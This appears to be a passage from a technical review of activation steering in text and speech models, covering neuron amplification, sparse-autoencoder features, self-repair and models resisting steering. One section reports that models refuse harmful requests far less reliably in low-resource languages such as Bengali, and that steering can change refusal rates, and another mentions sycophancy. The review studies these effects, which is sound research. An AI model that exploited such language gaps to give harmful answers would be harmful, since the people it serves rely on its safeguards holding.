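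Average scores rose on all five benchmarks in both models, by 0.2 to 5.3 points, but the changes varied widely by language. On a reading test where the model writes the answer, Llama gained 16.3 points in Spanish and 12.3 in German, while Qwen lost 7.1 in Hindi. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, Llama gained 7.1 points in Swahili and lost 2.7 in Arabic. The method leaves English inputs alone, so English scores didn't change.

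It is unclear whether multiplying neurons works better than clamping them. On the reading test, clamping neurons to their averages cut Qwen's score from 32.7 to 21.8, while multiplying them raised it to 33.9. However, the clamp also changed English, and the drop in the English score from 48.9 to 14.5 accounts for about 3 of the 11 points lost. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the two methods scored almost the same in Qwen. Pokharel and colleagues also shrink the shared neurons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying instead of clamping.

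Multiplication has little effect on inactive neurons. It can reinforce Swahili when the input is in Swahili, but introducing a language that isn't in the input requires clamping or shifting the neurons' activations, as in the translation test.

### Amplifying safety neurons across languages

Many models refuse harmful requests reliably in English but much less so in languages with little training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English and 179 of the same requests in Bengali. They asked whether neurons linked to safe behaviour in English could improve safety in other languages.

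To find such neurons, they ran harmful and harmless requests through the model and compared each neuron's average activation. They kept a neuron if the difference was more than two standard deviations above the layer's average, or if it was large compared with the neuron's variation between requests. If the differences followed a bell curve, the first rule alone would select about 2.3% of neurons, or about 180 in a layer of 8,000. This experiment, too, probably changed hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

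Multiplying the activations of the English safety neurons by a factor greater than 1 lowered the rate of harmful responses in several languages, though the size of the effect varied considerably. Liang and colleagues link this variation to the overlap between a language's safety neurons and the English ones, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Languages with little training data shared few safety neurons with English. The researchers think amplification in these languages only strengthens a pattern that doesn't match the English one, so they edited the model's weights instead. The edit still left 144 unsafe answers in Bengali.

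A lower rate of harmful responses doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at refusing. Liang and colleagues selected neurons that respond to harmful requests, and amplifying them might make the model treat harmless requests as harmful too. Amplifying them enough to garble the text would also lower the rate, since garbled text isn't harmful. Liang and colleagues tested the model's general abilities after the weight edit but report no such test after amplifying the neurons. They also don't compare the effect with amplifying the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

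### Multiplying neurons or moving along a subspace

Multiplying every chosen neuron by the same factor may work poorly, even when they are the right neurons. Wang and colleagues compared this method with an alternative in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. A classifier that favours small sets picked out 20 to 61 neurons per model that distinguished repetitive from ordinary text. The same procedure picked 42 to 101 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

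The first method multiplied each selected activation by 1 + α. The second used the directions in which these neurons tend to vary together. If x is the vector of activations, μ its average and P the projection onto those directions, the second method computes:

x becomes x + α · P(x − μ)

This method multiplies the deviation from the average by 1 + α, but only along the chosen directions. If a neuron is always active at about the same level, multiplying its activation by 3 triples its output on every token, while this method barely changes it, because the neuron hardly deviates from its average.

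Wang and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2, so the multiplier ranged from −1 to 3. Across this range, the share of repetitive outputs rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points with multiplied neurons and 11.9 points with the subspace. Both methods increased repetition in all 23 models, though for each method there were eight models in which the rate stayed flat or fell at one or more steps. The researchers caution against ranking the methods by these numbers because a given α represents a different amount of change in each.

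Without intervention, the models repeated themselves in about 86% of the tests on average, which left little room for an increase. The model with the largest response was a small Qwen chat model, whose repetition rate under the subspace method rose from 32% at α = −2 to 84% at α = 2. Its rate without intervention was about 82%, so nearly all of the change came from suppressing repetition.

The fall in repetition at negative doses suggests that these neurons have a specific effect, because general damage would be unlikely to make a model less repetitive. This is better evidence against collapse, which also makes a model repeat itself, than the perplexity results are. Wang and colleagues point out that perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, hardly changed in most models, but repeated text is easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't exclude collapse.

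### One unit or hundreds?

Single units have had their clearest effects on choices that the network has to make anyway. Every verb needs a form and every answer has to be in some language, so changing one unit can favour an alternative that the network can already produce. Number and gender in translation are also choices of this kind, but they were hard to control even with five neurons, so a property with only two possible values is not necessarily easy to switch.

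Researchers have used tens to thousands of neurons to control broader tendencies such as repetition or unsafe answers. These counts come from the selection rules, such as the lowest 1% by entropy or a cutoff of two standard deviations. None of these studies removed neurons one by one to find the smallest group that still worked. Lakretz and colleagues came closest to measuring how many units a property needs, by removing every unit in turn. They found two units that mattered for long sentences and no single unit that mattered for short ones.

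Scaling a unit can completely change an individual output without doing so every time. The tense neuron, for example, produced the present tense in only two-thirds of cases. Liu's language neuron came closest to a reliable switch, succeeding 12 times out of 12, but a neuron that failed on one prompt in five would still succeed on all 12 about 7% of the time. Nobody counted how often the sentiment unit worked. In the experiments on repetition and safety, amplification changed only how often the behaviour occurred, and multiplying neurons usually changed the repetition rate by a few percentage points.

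## Does the method work in speech models that generate token by token?

Steering works for some properties of speech, but not yet with single neurons. In 2026, researchers made current speech models talk faster, laugh or imitate a different speaker by changing thousands of neurons at once or by moving activations along a direction spread over many dimensions. None found a raw neuron as effective as the latent variable that makes a speech GAN produce [s].

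### How current speech generators differ from speech GANs

A speech GAN turns one random vector into a finished clip and takes no text. Most systems that build speech from audio tokens now generate them one at a time, according to *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025). A language model predicts each token from the text, the earlier tokens and usually a short recording of the voice to imitate. In *CosyVoice 2* (2024), the tokens mainly encode what the speaker says, and a second network turns them into sound and adds the speaker's timbre. Other systems use no audio tokens. *VoxCPM* (2025), for example, predicts each short stretch of sound as continuous values, given the text and all earlier stretches.

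In these systems, an intervention usually has to act at every step, and it may miss any property that a later network adds.

An older system had single dimensions for some of these properties because its designers trained it to have them. Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis*, added 16 latent variables to Tacotron 2, a recurrent text-to-speech model. During training, an encoder computed these variables from the recording that the model had to reproduce, so they could encode features of the speech that the text didn't specify. The design also encouraged the variables to vary independently. The researchers changed one variable at a time and found that separate variables controlled pitch, speaking rate and accent.

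In a model trained on artificially noisy recordings, one variable set the noise level. It separated clean from noisy speech with a score of 21.5, while the next best variable scored 0.6. In another model, trained on volunteers' audiobook recordings, two variables controlled noise, one for low frequencies and one for a wide range of frequencies. Training for separate variables didn't guarantee one variable per property. Today's speech language models generally lack such input variables, so researchers have to look for controls among the activations.

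### Thousands of neurons for one emotion

Zhao and colleagues searched for emotion neurons in three models that both understand and produce speech. The models had to repeat a neutral recording in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice without changing the words. The researchers kept only the attempts in which a classifier detected the requested emotion and the word error rate was at most 15%. Without this filter, refusals and invented sentences would have affected the choice of neurons.

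For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active during successful attempts at each emotion. The best of their four selection rules scored each neuron by the gap between its two highest activation rates. For example, a neuron active on 60% of steps for happy speech and 35% for sad speech, its second-highest rate, would score 0.25 as a happiness neuron. They kept the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, which is about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B if its language model is the same size as the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

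Doubling the activations of these neurons in the Qwen model made the requested emotion somewhat more common. The share of outputs with that emotion rose by 4.3 percentage points from 25.1% according to one classifier, and by 3.6 points from 11.9% according to a second. Doubling the activations of the same number of random neurons added 0.5 and 0.0 points, respectively.

To test whether the effect was specific, the researchers also asked for one emotion while amplifying the neurons of another. This changed how often the requested emotion appeared by only +0.3 and −0.1 points on average. Amplifying anger neurons, for example, doesn't help the model sound happy, but it apparently doesn't prevent it either, as a strong control for anger might.

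Strong scaling made the Qwen model get more words wrong. Its word error rate was 19.0% without intervention. Multiplying the activations by 1.3 to 1.5 kept the rate below 21%, but the gain in emotion was at most 2 points. Doubling them raised the rate to 29.7%, and tripling them raised it to 203.7%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, so with tripled activations the model must have added, on average, more than one word for every word in the original. That audio still scored 3.91 out of 5 on an automatic measure of naturalness, compared with 4.00 without intervention, so the naturalness score alone would not have revealed the problem.

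Tripling also produced the largest gains in emotion, 8.9 points by the first classifier and 20.7 by the second. Zhao and colleagues included the second classifier, a language model that understands speech, partly to check whether the words influence the judgement. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from emotional wording rather than a more emotional voice.

Adding a constant to the activations made sad speech more common but had no consistent effect on the other emotions. This may be because every neuron received the same constant, although their usual activations differ. Setting the neurons to zero made the requested emotion less common, which suggests that the model normally uses them to express it.

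Twenty listeners compared outputs with and without doubled activations and chose the one that better matched the requested emotion. They preferred the doubled version in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%. This 35-point gap is compatible with the 4-point effect because a listener can notice that one clip is slightly happier than another even if neither is happy enough for a classifier to label it happy.

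The results varied between models and speakers. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the selected neurons had about as little effect as random ones. In the Qwen model, the effect on anger persisted with new speakers, but the effect on happiness nearly disappeared. The procedure failed in the part of the Qwen model that turns the language model's output into speech, so the usable neurons were in the language model.

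These neurons are not the only ones that can control emotion. When people, instead of a classifier, judged which attempts had succeeded, the procedure selected mostly different neurons. On average, 12% of the neurons in either set were in both. Yet doubling the values of the second set raised the requested emotion by 3.2 and 2.9 points, nearly as much as doubling those of the first, and increased the word error rate by about half as much as the first set did.

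### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Andrylie and colleagues found language-specific directions in a text model using a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector with a few entries, called features, from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has more features than the model has dimensions, so properties that share neurons through superposition can each have their own feature. An experimenter can then change one feature with less effect on the other properties.

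Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) applied this method to CosyVoice3 in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. The model's residual stream has 896 dimensions, and their sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active per token. To label a feature, they gave Google's Gemini model the text or one-second audio clips that activated the feature most strongly. They then tested three features from layer 20 on 40 voices reading 10 texts each.

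To steer a feature, they encode the stream as a list of feature activations z, add a constant to one of them, and decode the list back into a stream vector:

z becomes z + α · (the feature's usual scale)

Changing one number in the autoencoder adds a steering vector to the stream. This vector is a multiple of the feature's direction, which generally involves many of the 896 dimensions. At layer 20, the autoencoder captured only 82% of the variation in the stream, so passing the stream through it alters the stream even when α is 0.

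| Feature | Measure | Negative α | No steering | Positive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | Voiced duration | 10.57 s (α = −50) | 3.96 s | 2.75 s (α = 50) |
| Gender | Estimated probability of a male voice | 0.944 (α = −50) | 0.629 | 0.063 (α = 50) |
| Laughter | Estimated probability of laughter | not reported | 0.015 | 0.791 (α = 60) |

The rate feature has the widest range, but equal doses in opposite directions have unequal effects. At −50 the voiced part lasts 2.7 times as long as usual, while at 50 it is only about 30% shorter. Koriagin and colleagues report that the words stay the same, which duration alone would not establish because repeated or added sounds also make a clip longer.

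The gender feature worked in both directions, for prompts in both male and female voices. The averages don't show whether a given voice changes gradually or flips at some steering strength. Similarly, an average laughter probability of 0.791 could mean clear laughter in about four clips out of five or something resembling laughter in all of them.

A change in the language model can alter a speaker's apparent gender, even though *CosyVoice 2* adds timbre at a later stage, probably because the tokens in *CosyVoice 3* carry more than words. According to *CosyVoice 3* (2025), its tokenizer learned to recognise emotions, sound events and speaker characteristics as well as speech, so the language model can pass on some information about laughter and gender through the tokens.

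A sparse autoencoder can also split one property across several features. Layer 20 has a second laughter feature besides the one that Koriagin and colleagues steered. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied another system, IndexTTS2. They found that one feature was enough to move speech steadily towards happiness, while anger and sadness responded better to three or six. When they enlarged the dictionary from 4,096 to 10,240 features, the emotions split across more of them, so what a single feature covers depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

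Du and colleagues also compared their selected features with random ones. Scores on an automatic measure of similarity to angry speech barely differed, at 0.912 for six selected features and 0.892 for six random ones. Listeners heard a clear difference, rating the match with the intended emotion at 3.22 out of 5 for selected features and 1.82 for random ones. An ordinary steering vector, the average difference between emotional and neutral speech, scored 3.10, almost as high as the selected features. The main advantage of the selected features appeared when steering was strong, with a word error rate of 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for the steering vector.

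### Reading a speaker's identity without controlling it

A researcher can often decode a property from a model's activations with a simple classifier, called a probe. *Decodability Is Not Controllability* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether successful decoding indicates a good place to intervene. It uses VoxCPM2, a successor to VoxCPM that speaks a text in the voice of a reference recording. One part of this model is an eight-layer transformer (L0 to L7). The transformer computes a vector for every position in the recording and the text, but the network that generates the sound receives only the vector at the last position.

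For a source speaker A and a target speaker B, the researchers ran the model on a recording of each and subtracted A's vectors from B's. They added the difference once, to A's vectors at one layer, before the model began generating speech. They repeated this for 60 pairs drawn from 30 speakers.

Changes in similarity to A and in word errors showed whether an edit affected the audio. An edit succeeded only if it made the voice more similar to B than before and closer to B than to A. A drop in similarity to A was not enough, because a damaged voice also sounds less like A.

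| Edited vectors | Probe accuracy | Change in similarity to B | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, L0 | 94.7% | +0.326 | 60 of 60 |
| Recording, L3 | 96.3% | +0.227 | 52 of 60 |
| Recording, L7 | 97.0% | 0.000 | 0 of 60 |
| Last position, L0 | 63.7% | +0.020 | 1 of 60 |
| Last position, L7 | 93.3% | +0.042 | 7 of 60 |

At L7, the probe identified the speaker from the recording's vectors 97% of the time, but editing those vectors had no effect. L7 is the last layer, so no other position uses the vectors afterward and an edit to them cannot reach the sound. The result shows that decoding doesn't imply control, but it was predictable from the architecture. L5 is more informative because two later layers could still carry the edit to the last position, but the edit failed for all 25 pairs tested.

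Edits at the last position affect the sound, and at L7 a probe identifies the speaker there 93% of the time. But the edits mostly caused word errors, which may be partly due to their size. Zheng and colleagues gave every edit the same total length, so editing the last position alone changed it as much as editing the whole recording changed all its positions combined. If the recording had 100 positions with equal differences, the last position would receive about ten times its natural difference. Smaller edits might have worked better.

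The edit works at L0 because adding B − A to A gives B, so at full strength it replaces A's vectors with B's at every position of the recording. Later layers then process B's voice, although earlier parts of the model have already processed A's. The full-strength edit is therefore closer to activation patching than to scaling a dimension. On the same 25 pairs, a half-strength edit raised similarity to B by 0.186 and a full-strength edit raised it by 0.387, so some gradual control may be possible. An edit at five times full strength raised it by 0.342.

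The control edits at L0 show that moving away from A does not necessarily mean moving towards B. On average, the edit towards B lowered similarity to A from about 0.64 to 0.17 and raised similarity to B from 0.14 to 0.47. An equally large edit at right angles to it lowered similarity to A by 0.195 but also slightly lowered similarity to B. Listeners who heard a new recording of B chose the edit towards B over the right-angled one in 72.3% of trials.

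In a second system, dots.tts, the edit towards B never succeeded. At the first layer, it lowered similarity to A by 0.197 but brought the voice no closer to B. It also raised the word error rate to 47.5%, compared with 10.7% for an equally large edit at right angles to it. This model also sends a separate summary of the speaker's voice directly to the network that generates the sound. Disabling this summary reduced similarity to A from 0.849 to 0.006. As long as the summary still described A, edits to the language model could damage A's voice but not replace it.

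Models that answer questions about speech show a similar gap. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the emotion information a probe can decode has only a limited effect on the model's answer.

### Dials, switches and properties that resist

Speaking rate behaves most like a dial. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, confirmed this in three systems without a sparse autoencoder. They sped up and slowed down the same recordings, ran them through each model, and took the difference between the average activations as a direction v of length 1. They then compared a constant shift along v with a clamp:

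h becomes h + (target − s) · v

Here h is the activation vector and s is its current position along v. The clamp makes a large correction when the speech is far from the target rate and none when it has reached it. At a strong slow setting, the difference was large:

| System | Unsteered | Constant shift | Clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.54 words/s, 6.6% errors | 0.56 words/s, 86.1% errors | 2.14 words/s, 8.6% errors |
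| MOSS-TTS | 3.48 words/s, 13.5% errors | 0.67 words/s, 40.6% errors | 2.05 words/s, 9.1% errors |
| CosyVoice2 | 3.44 words/s, 7.3% errors | 2.13 words/s, 55.3% errors | 2.46 words/s, 16.2% errors |

With the constant shift, 92% of the Qwen outputs never ended by themselves. Each slowed token became part of the input for the next one, and the model then received the same shift again, however slow the speech already was. On a very long sentence, a shift towards faster speech made the same model keep speeding up until the end, while with the clamp the speech reached a steady rate within a few words.

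The control is only roughly calibrated. On 1,088 new sentences, settings meant to multiply the speaking rate by 0.75 actually gave 0.68 to 0.77, and settings meant for 1.25 gave 1.21 to 1.33. The clamp is not always better than the shift. When used to speed up CosyVoice2, the clamp raised the word error rate from 2.4% to 17.6%, while the shift raised it to 4.2%. Probes could detect the speaking rate at nearly every layer of all three systems, but clamping changed it only near the middle layers, so here too the researchers had to intervene to find the right layer.

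Pitch may also be adjustable by degrees. One of Du and colleagues' features raised average pitch by 23 Hz without significantly changing duration, though it also made the voice louder. Laughter and gender are closer to all-or-nothing, because listeners tend to hear laughter as present or absent and a voice as male or female. For each, a single feature made the change in most cases.

Emotion is harder to control. Changing it takes several features or thousands of neurons, and in Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the steering strengths with the largest effects also changed the words. Speaker identity involves more than gender, and the edits that succeeded in changing it replaced the vectors for a whole recording.

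Steering controls intonation only partly, even though questions and statements differ mainly in whether the pitch rises or falls on the last word. Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, computed a steering vector from recordings of people imitating standard question and statement melodies. In two systems, the vector moved 56% to 72% of outputs across the boundary between question and statement, but few of them had the intended melody. Of the statements steered towards the question melody, only 11% in one system and 1% in the other came closest to that melody, and most ended on a high, level pitch instead. Steering questions towards statements also made the voice hoarser or breathier.

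The choice of direction mattered as much as the choice of layer. In a related test on one of the systems, Vigneaux and Cole edited finished outputs along the average difference between questions and statements, which moved the pitch about three-quarters of the way from one to the other. A probe's direction separated questions from statements equally well, but editing along it moved the pitch only 5% of the way.

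## Why can a sequence model undo an intervention on one unit?

Changing one unit may have little effect because other units carry the same information, because later layers offset the change, or because the model returns to its original course as it processes the text it has already generated. None of these mechanisms requires the model to detect the intervention. Most of the evidence comes from removing components, often whole layers or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions), so it applies only indirectly to single neurons.

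### Redundant units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether a network depends most on the units that respond to one class of input and little else. They used three image classifiers and calculated each unit's selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

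In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage done by removing it. In a network that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

Redundancy is one possible explanation. If two units both respond to cats, removing either one leaves the other. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up by Amjad and colleagues that supports this. They got the same result when they removed single units, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many together.

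Averaging over all inputs can also hide a unit's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter for the accuracy of particular classes, even though single units contribute little to overall accuracy. Similarly, removing one of the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in a language model did serious damage only in sentences with a misleading noun before the verb. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also cites a study of language models in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. The result from image classifiers therefore shows that high selectivity is not enough to identify a unit the network needs, but it doesn't show that selective units are unimportant in general.

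Training can encourage redundancy. Dropout, a common technique, turns off random units during training, which can lead a network to store the same information in several units so that it still works when some are off. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the share dropout had turned off.

### Later layers that compensate

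In compensation, a later component changes its output because an earlier one is missing, whereas redundant units carry the same information with or without an intervention. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. To remove an attention layer, they replaced its output with the same layer's output on a different prompt.

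They compared the resulting change in the score of the model's preferred token with the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to that score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If removing a component with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

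Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. The lost effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23, where one accounted for 92% of the variation in the other. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token but lowered it less after the intervention. By layer 23, the MLP blocks accounted for almost all of the compensation.

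The name "self-repair" is somewhat misleading for the MLP blocks, because they contribute by no longer cancelling part of the removed component's effect. Suppose a component adds 1 to a token's score and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although nothing has taken over the component's role. The same response would weaken amplification. If the subtraction stays proportional, tripling the component's output raises the net gain to 0.9, instead of the 2.3 it would reach if the subtraction stayed at 0.7.

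Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads while models from several families read ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied from token to token. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active of them made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But which neurons compensated depended on the prompt. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens, so an experimenter couldn't prevent the compensation by turning off a fixed set of backup neurons.

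It is unclear why models compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Without that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job instead. They also mention evidence against this, including some basic types of head that seem to have no backup.

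### How normalisation restores a score

Some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A helpful head usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in a token's score as:

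change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

For example, if the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in length has restored 38% of the loss. If S/S′ were 1.06, the score would rise slightly.

This kind of repair may not protect the model's choice between two close alternatives, because normalisation raises the rival's score too. Suppose a rival token has a score of 8 and receives nothing from the head, so the first token originally leads by 2. After the removal, the scores are 9.69 and 8.16, a lead of 1.53, compared with 1.5 if S had stayed the same. Normalisation has restored over a third of the first token's lost score but only 6% of its lost lead.

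Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda advise treating this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. Some apparent self-repair is also a side effect of how they removed the head. For one head, S fell on every such token when they replaced its output with zeros, but on only 91% when they used its output from other text.

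### Correction in newer models

In most of the newer models tested, layers partly cancel each other even without an intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

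To test for cause and effect, the researchers multiplied one layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The larger the factor, the more the next layer opposed the contribution. At a factor of 0, the next layer often added something similar to the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers.

How much a layer corrects a change depends on the direction of the change. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to a small change Δ as λΔ, where λ depends on the direction of Δ, so (1 + λ)Δ remains after the layer responds. Among the directions that made up most of the previous layer's contribution, many had a λ near −1, which nearly cancels the change, and others had a λ near 0.5, which enlarges it by about half. Two neurons with output columns of equal norm could therefore differ greatly in how much of their effect survives the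 next layer.

When the researchers more than doubled the contribution, the correction no longer kept up with the increase. They suggest that this may be why some steering experiments need such strong interventions, and that experimenters should look for directions that the next layer doesn't correct. They didn't test either idea by steering a model, and they scaled whole layers rather than individual neurons.

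In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an early activation vector by a chosen angle in six open models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect near the end of the network. Rotations had little effect below a threshold angle. The threshold was lower for rotations towards a recognisable feature, such as gender or wealth, than for rotations towards a mixture of two features.

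This matters for single neurons because superposition can make a neuron's output column a mixture of features. But the difference between pushing along a feature and pushing along a mixture was small. The researchers summarise it with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model treats features and mixtures alike, and they measured about 2.3. An even mixture of two features to which the model is equally sensitive then needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either feature alone, or about 5% larger.

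### Error-correcting basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes regions of activation space, called basins, in which models absorb such changes. A block of layers brings the points in a basin closer together, relative to the surrounding space, and spreads points apart at the barrier between two basins. A small push leaves an activation in its basin, so later layers reduce the effect of the push. A push across the barrier moves the activation into another basin, which can change the model's behaviour.

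To find basins, the researchers draw a circle through an activation x in the direction u they want to explore, with u at right angles to x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The angle θ is 0° at the activation x and 180° at its opposite, −x, and every point on the circle has the same length as x. Passing these points through several layers shows how fast the output moves as θ changes. Low speed indicates a basin, and a peak in speed indicates a barrier.

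Pairs of activations from real text usually had a barrier between them, while pairs of artificial activations with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates tended to share a basin. Barrier height separated real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 in the models tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek in Llama 3.1 8B. They then used a steering vector to make the model continue English text in Chinese, adjusting the vector's strength for each token so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table gives the shares of next tokens that were Chinese and that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

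| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adapted to each token | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Tuning a fixed strength raised the share of Chinese tokens by 9 percentage points on Wikipedia and 16 on other web text. Adapting the strength added another 1 and 3 points. It helped most on text unlike the tuning text, where a fixed strength is most likely to be wrong. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method still fell 10 points short of the best possible result, so the lowest point of a basin is often not the best target. The test covers only the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep writing good Chinese.

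### Recovery in the middle of an answer

An intervention on a language model usually has to be repeated at every token, whereas a change to a GAN's latent variable acts once on the whole clip. The text written so far also influences what the language model writes next.

Text the model has already generated can preserve the effect of an intervention. When Finlayson and colleagues steered a Llama chat model only at the first token of its answer to "Why is the sky blue?", it refused to answer. The activations at later tokens lay in the refusal basin without further steering. Intervening on Liu's language neuron also had a lasting effect, but intervening on the arithmetic neuron usually did not.

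The text can also help a model recover while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, and used single features from sparse autoencoders to steer every token towards an unrelated topic. In one answer, Llama-3.3-70B started to describe standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well. Another model graded the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering still had some effect on the second attempt, which included an irrelevant law of optics.

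Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, a recovery rate of 3.8%. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The recovery counts exclude answers that drifted back to the topic without an explicit restart. Recovery was most common at steering strengths slightly below the researchers' standard. At high strengths, the text became repetitive.

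Off-topic text is evidently enough to prompt a restart, even when there is no steering for the model to detect. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it tried to correct itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded. Steering reduced the attempts to 2% to 3% of cases and their success rate to about 50%.

McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stays on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. They compared scores for steered text in three conditions. The text scored 8.7 with no earlier on-topic text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage that the model had written without steering, and 54.5 when it naturally followed a self-correction. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The researchers do not establish what explains the rest, but selection may account for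 some of it, because the natural continuations came from answers that had already recovered.

Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing comparable random features gave a rate of 4.2%. A prompt telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting had a much larger effect, raising the recovery rate to 14.8% of answers.

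### Is switching on easier than switching off?

When neurons are redundant, amplifying one can change a behaviour even if ablating it does not. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a score, and a behaviour appears when the score exceeds 5. Removing one neuron leaves a score of 9, so the behaviour continues. On an input where all ten are inactive, making one of them add 6 produces the behaviour. Ablation can remove only what the neuron was contributing, but an experimenter can keep increasing its activation until the text becomes incoherent.

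Setting the neuron to −5 would also stop the behaviour, since the total would be 4. But this adds an opposing signal instead of removing the original one, and the opposing signal is present even on inputs where the behaviour would never have occurred.

Interventions on sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that a behaviour can return after an experimenter suppresses the features linked to it, because the model can still produce the behaviour through parts of the residual stream that those features don't cover.

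*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar problem in a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. Suppressing the features that respond directly to a baseball bat replaced the bat with a ball. Suppressing features for the surrounding context left a plain wooden stick. Removing everything reminiscent of a bat or baseball required suppressing both sets. An experimenter who checked only whether the bat had disappeared would have counted the first intervention as a success.

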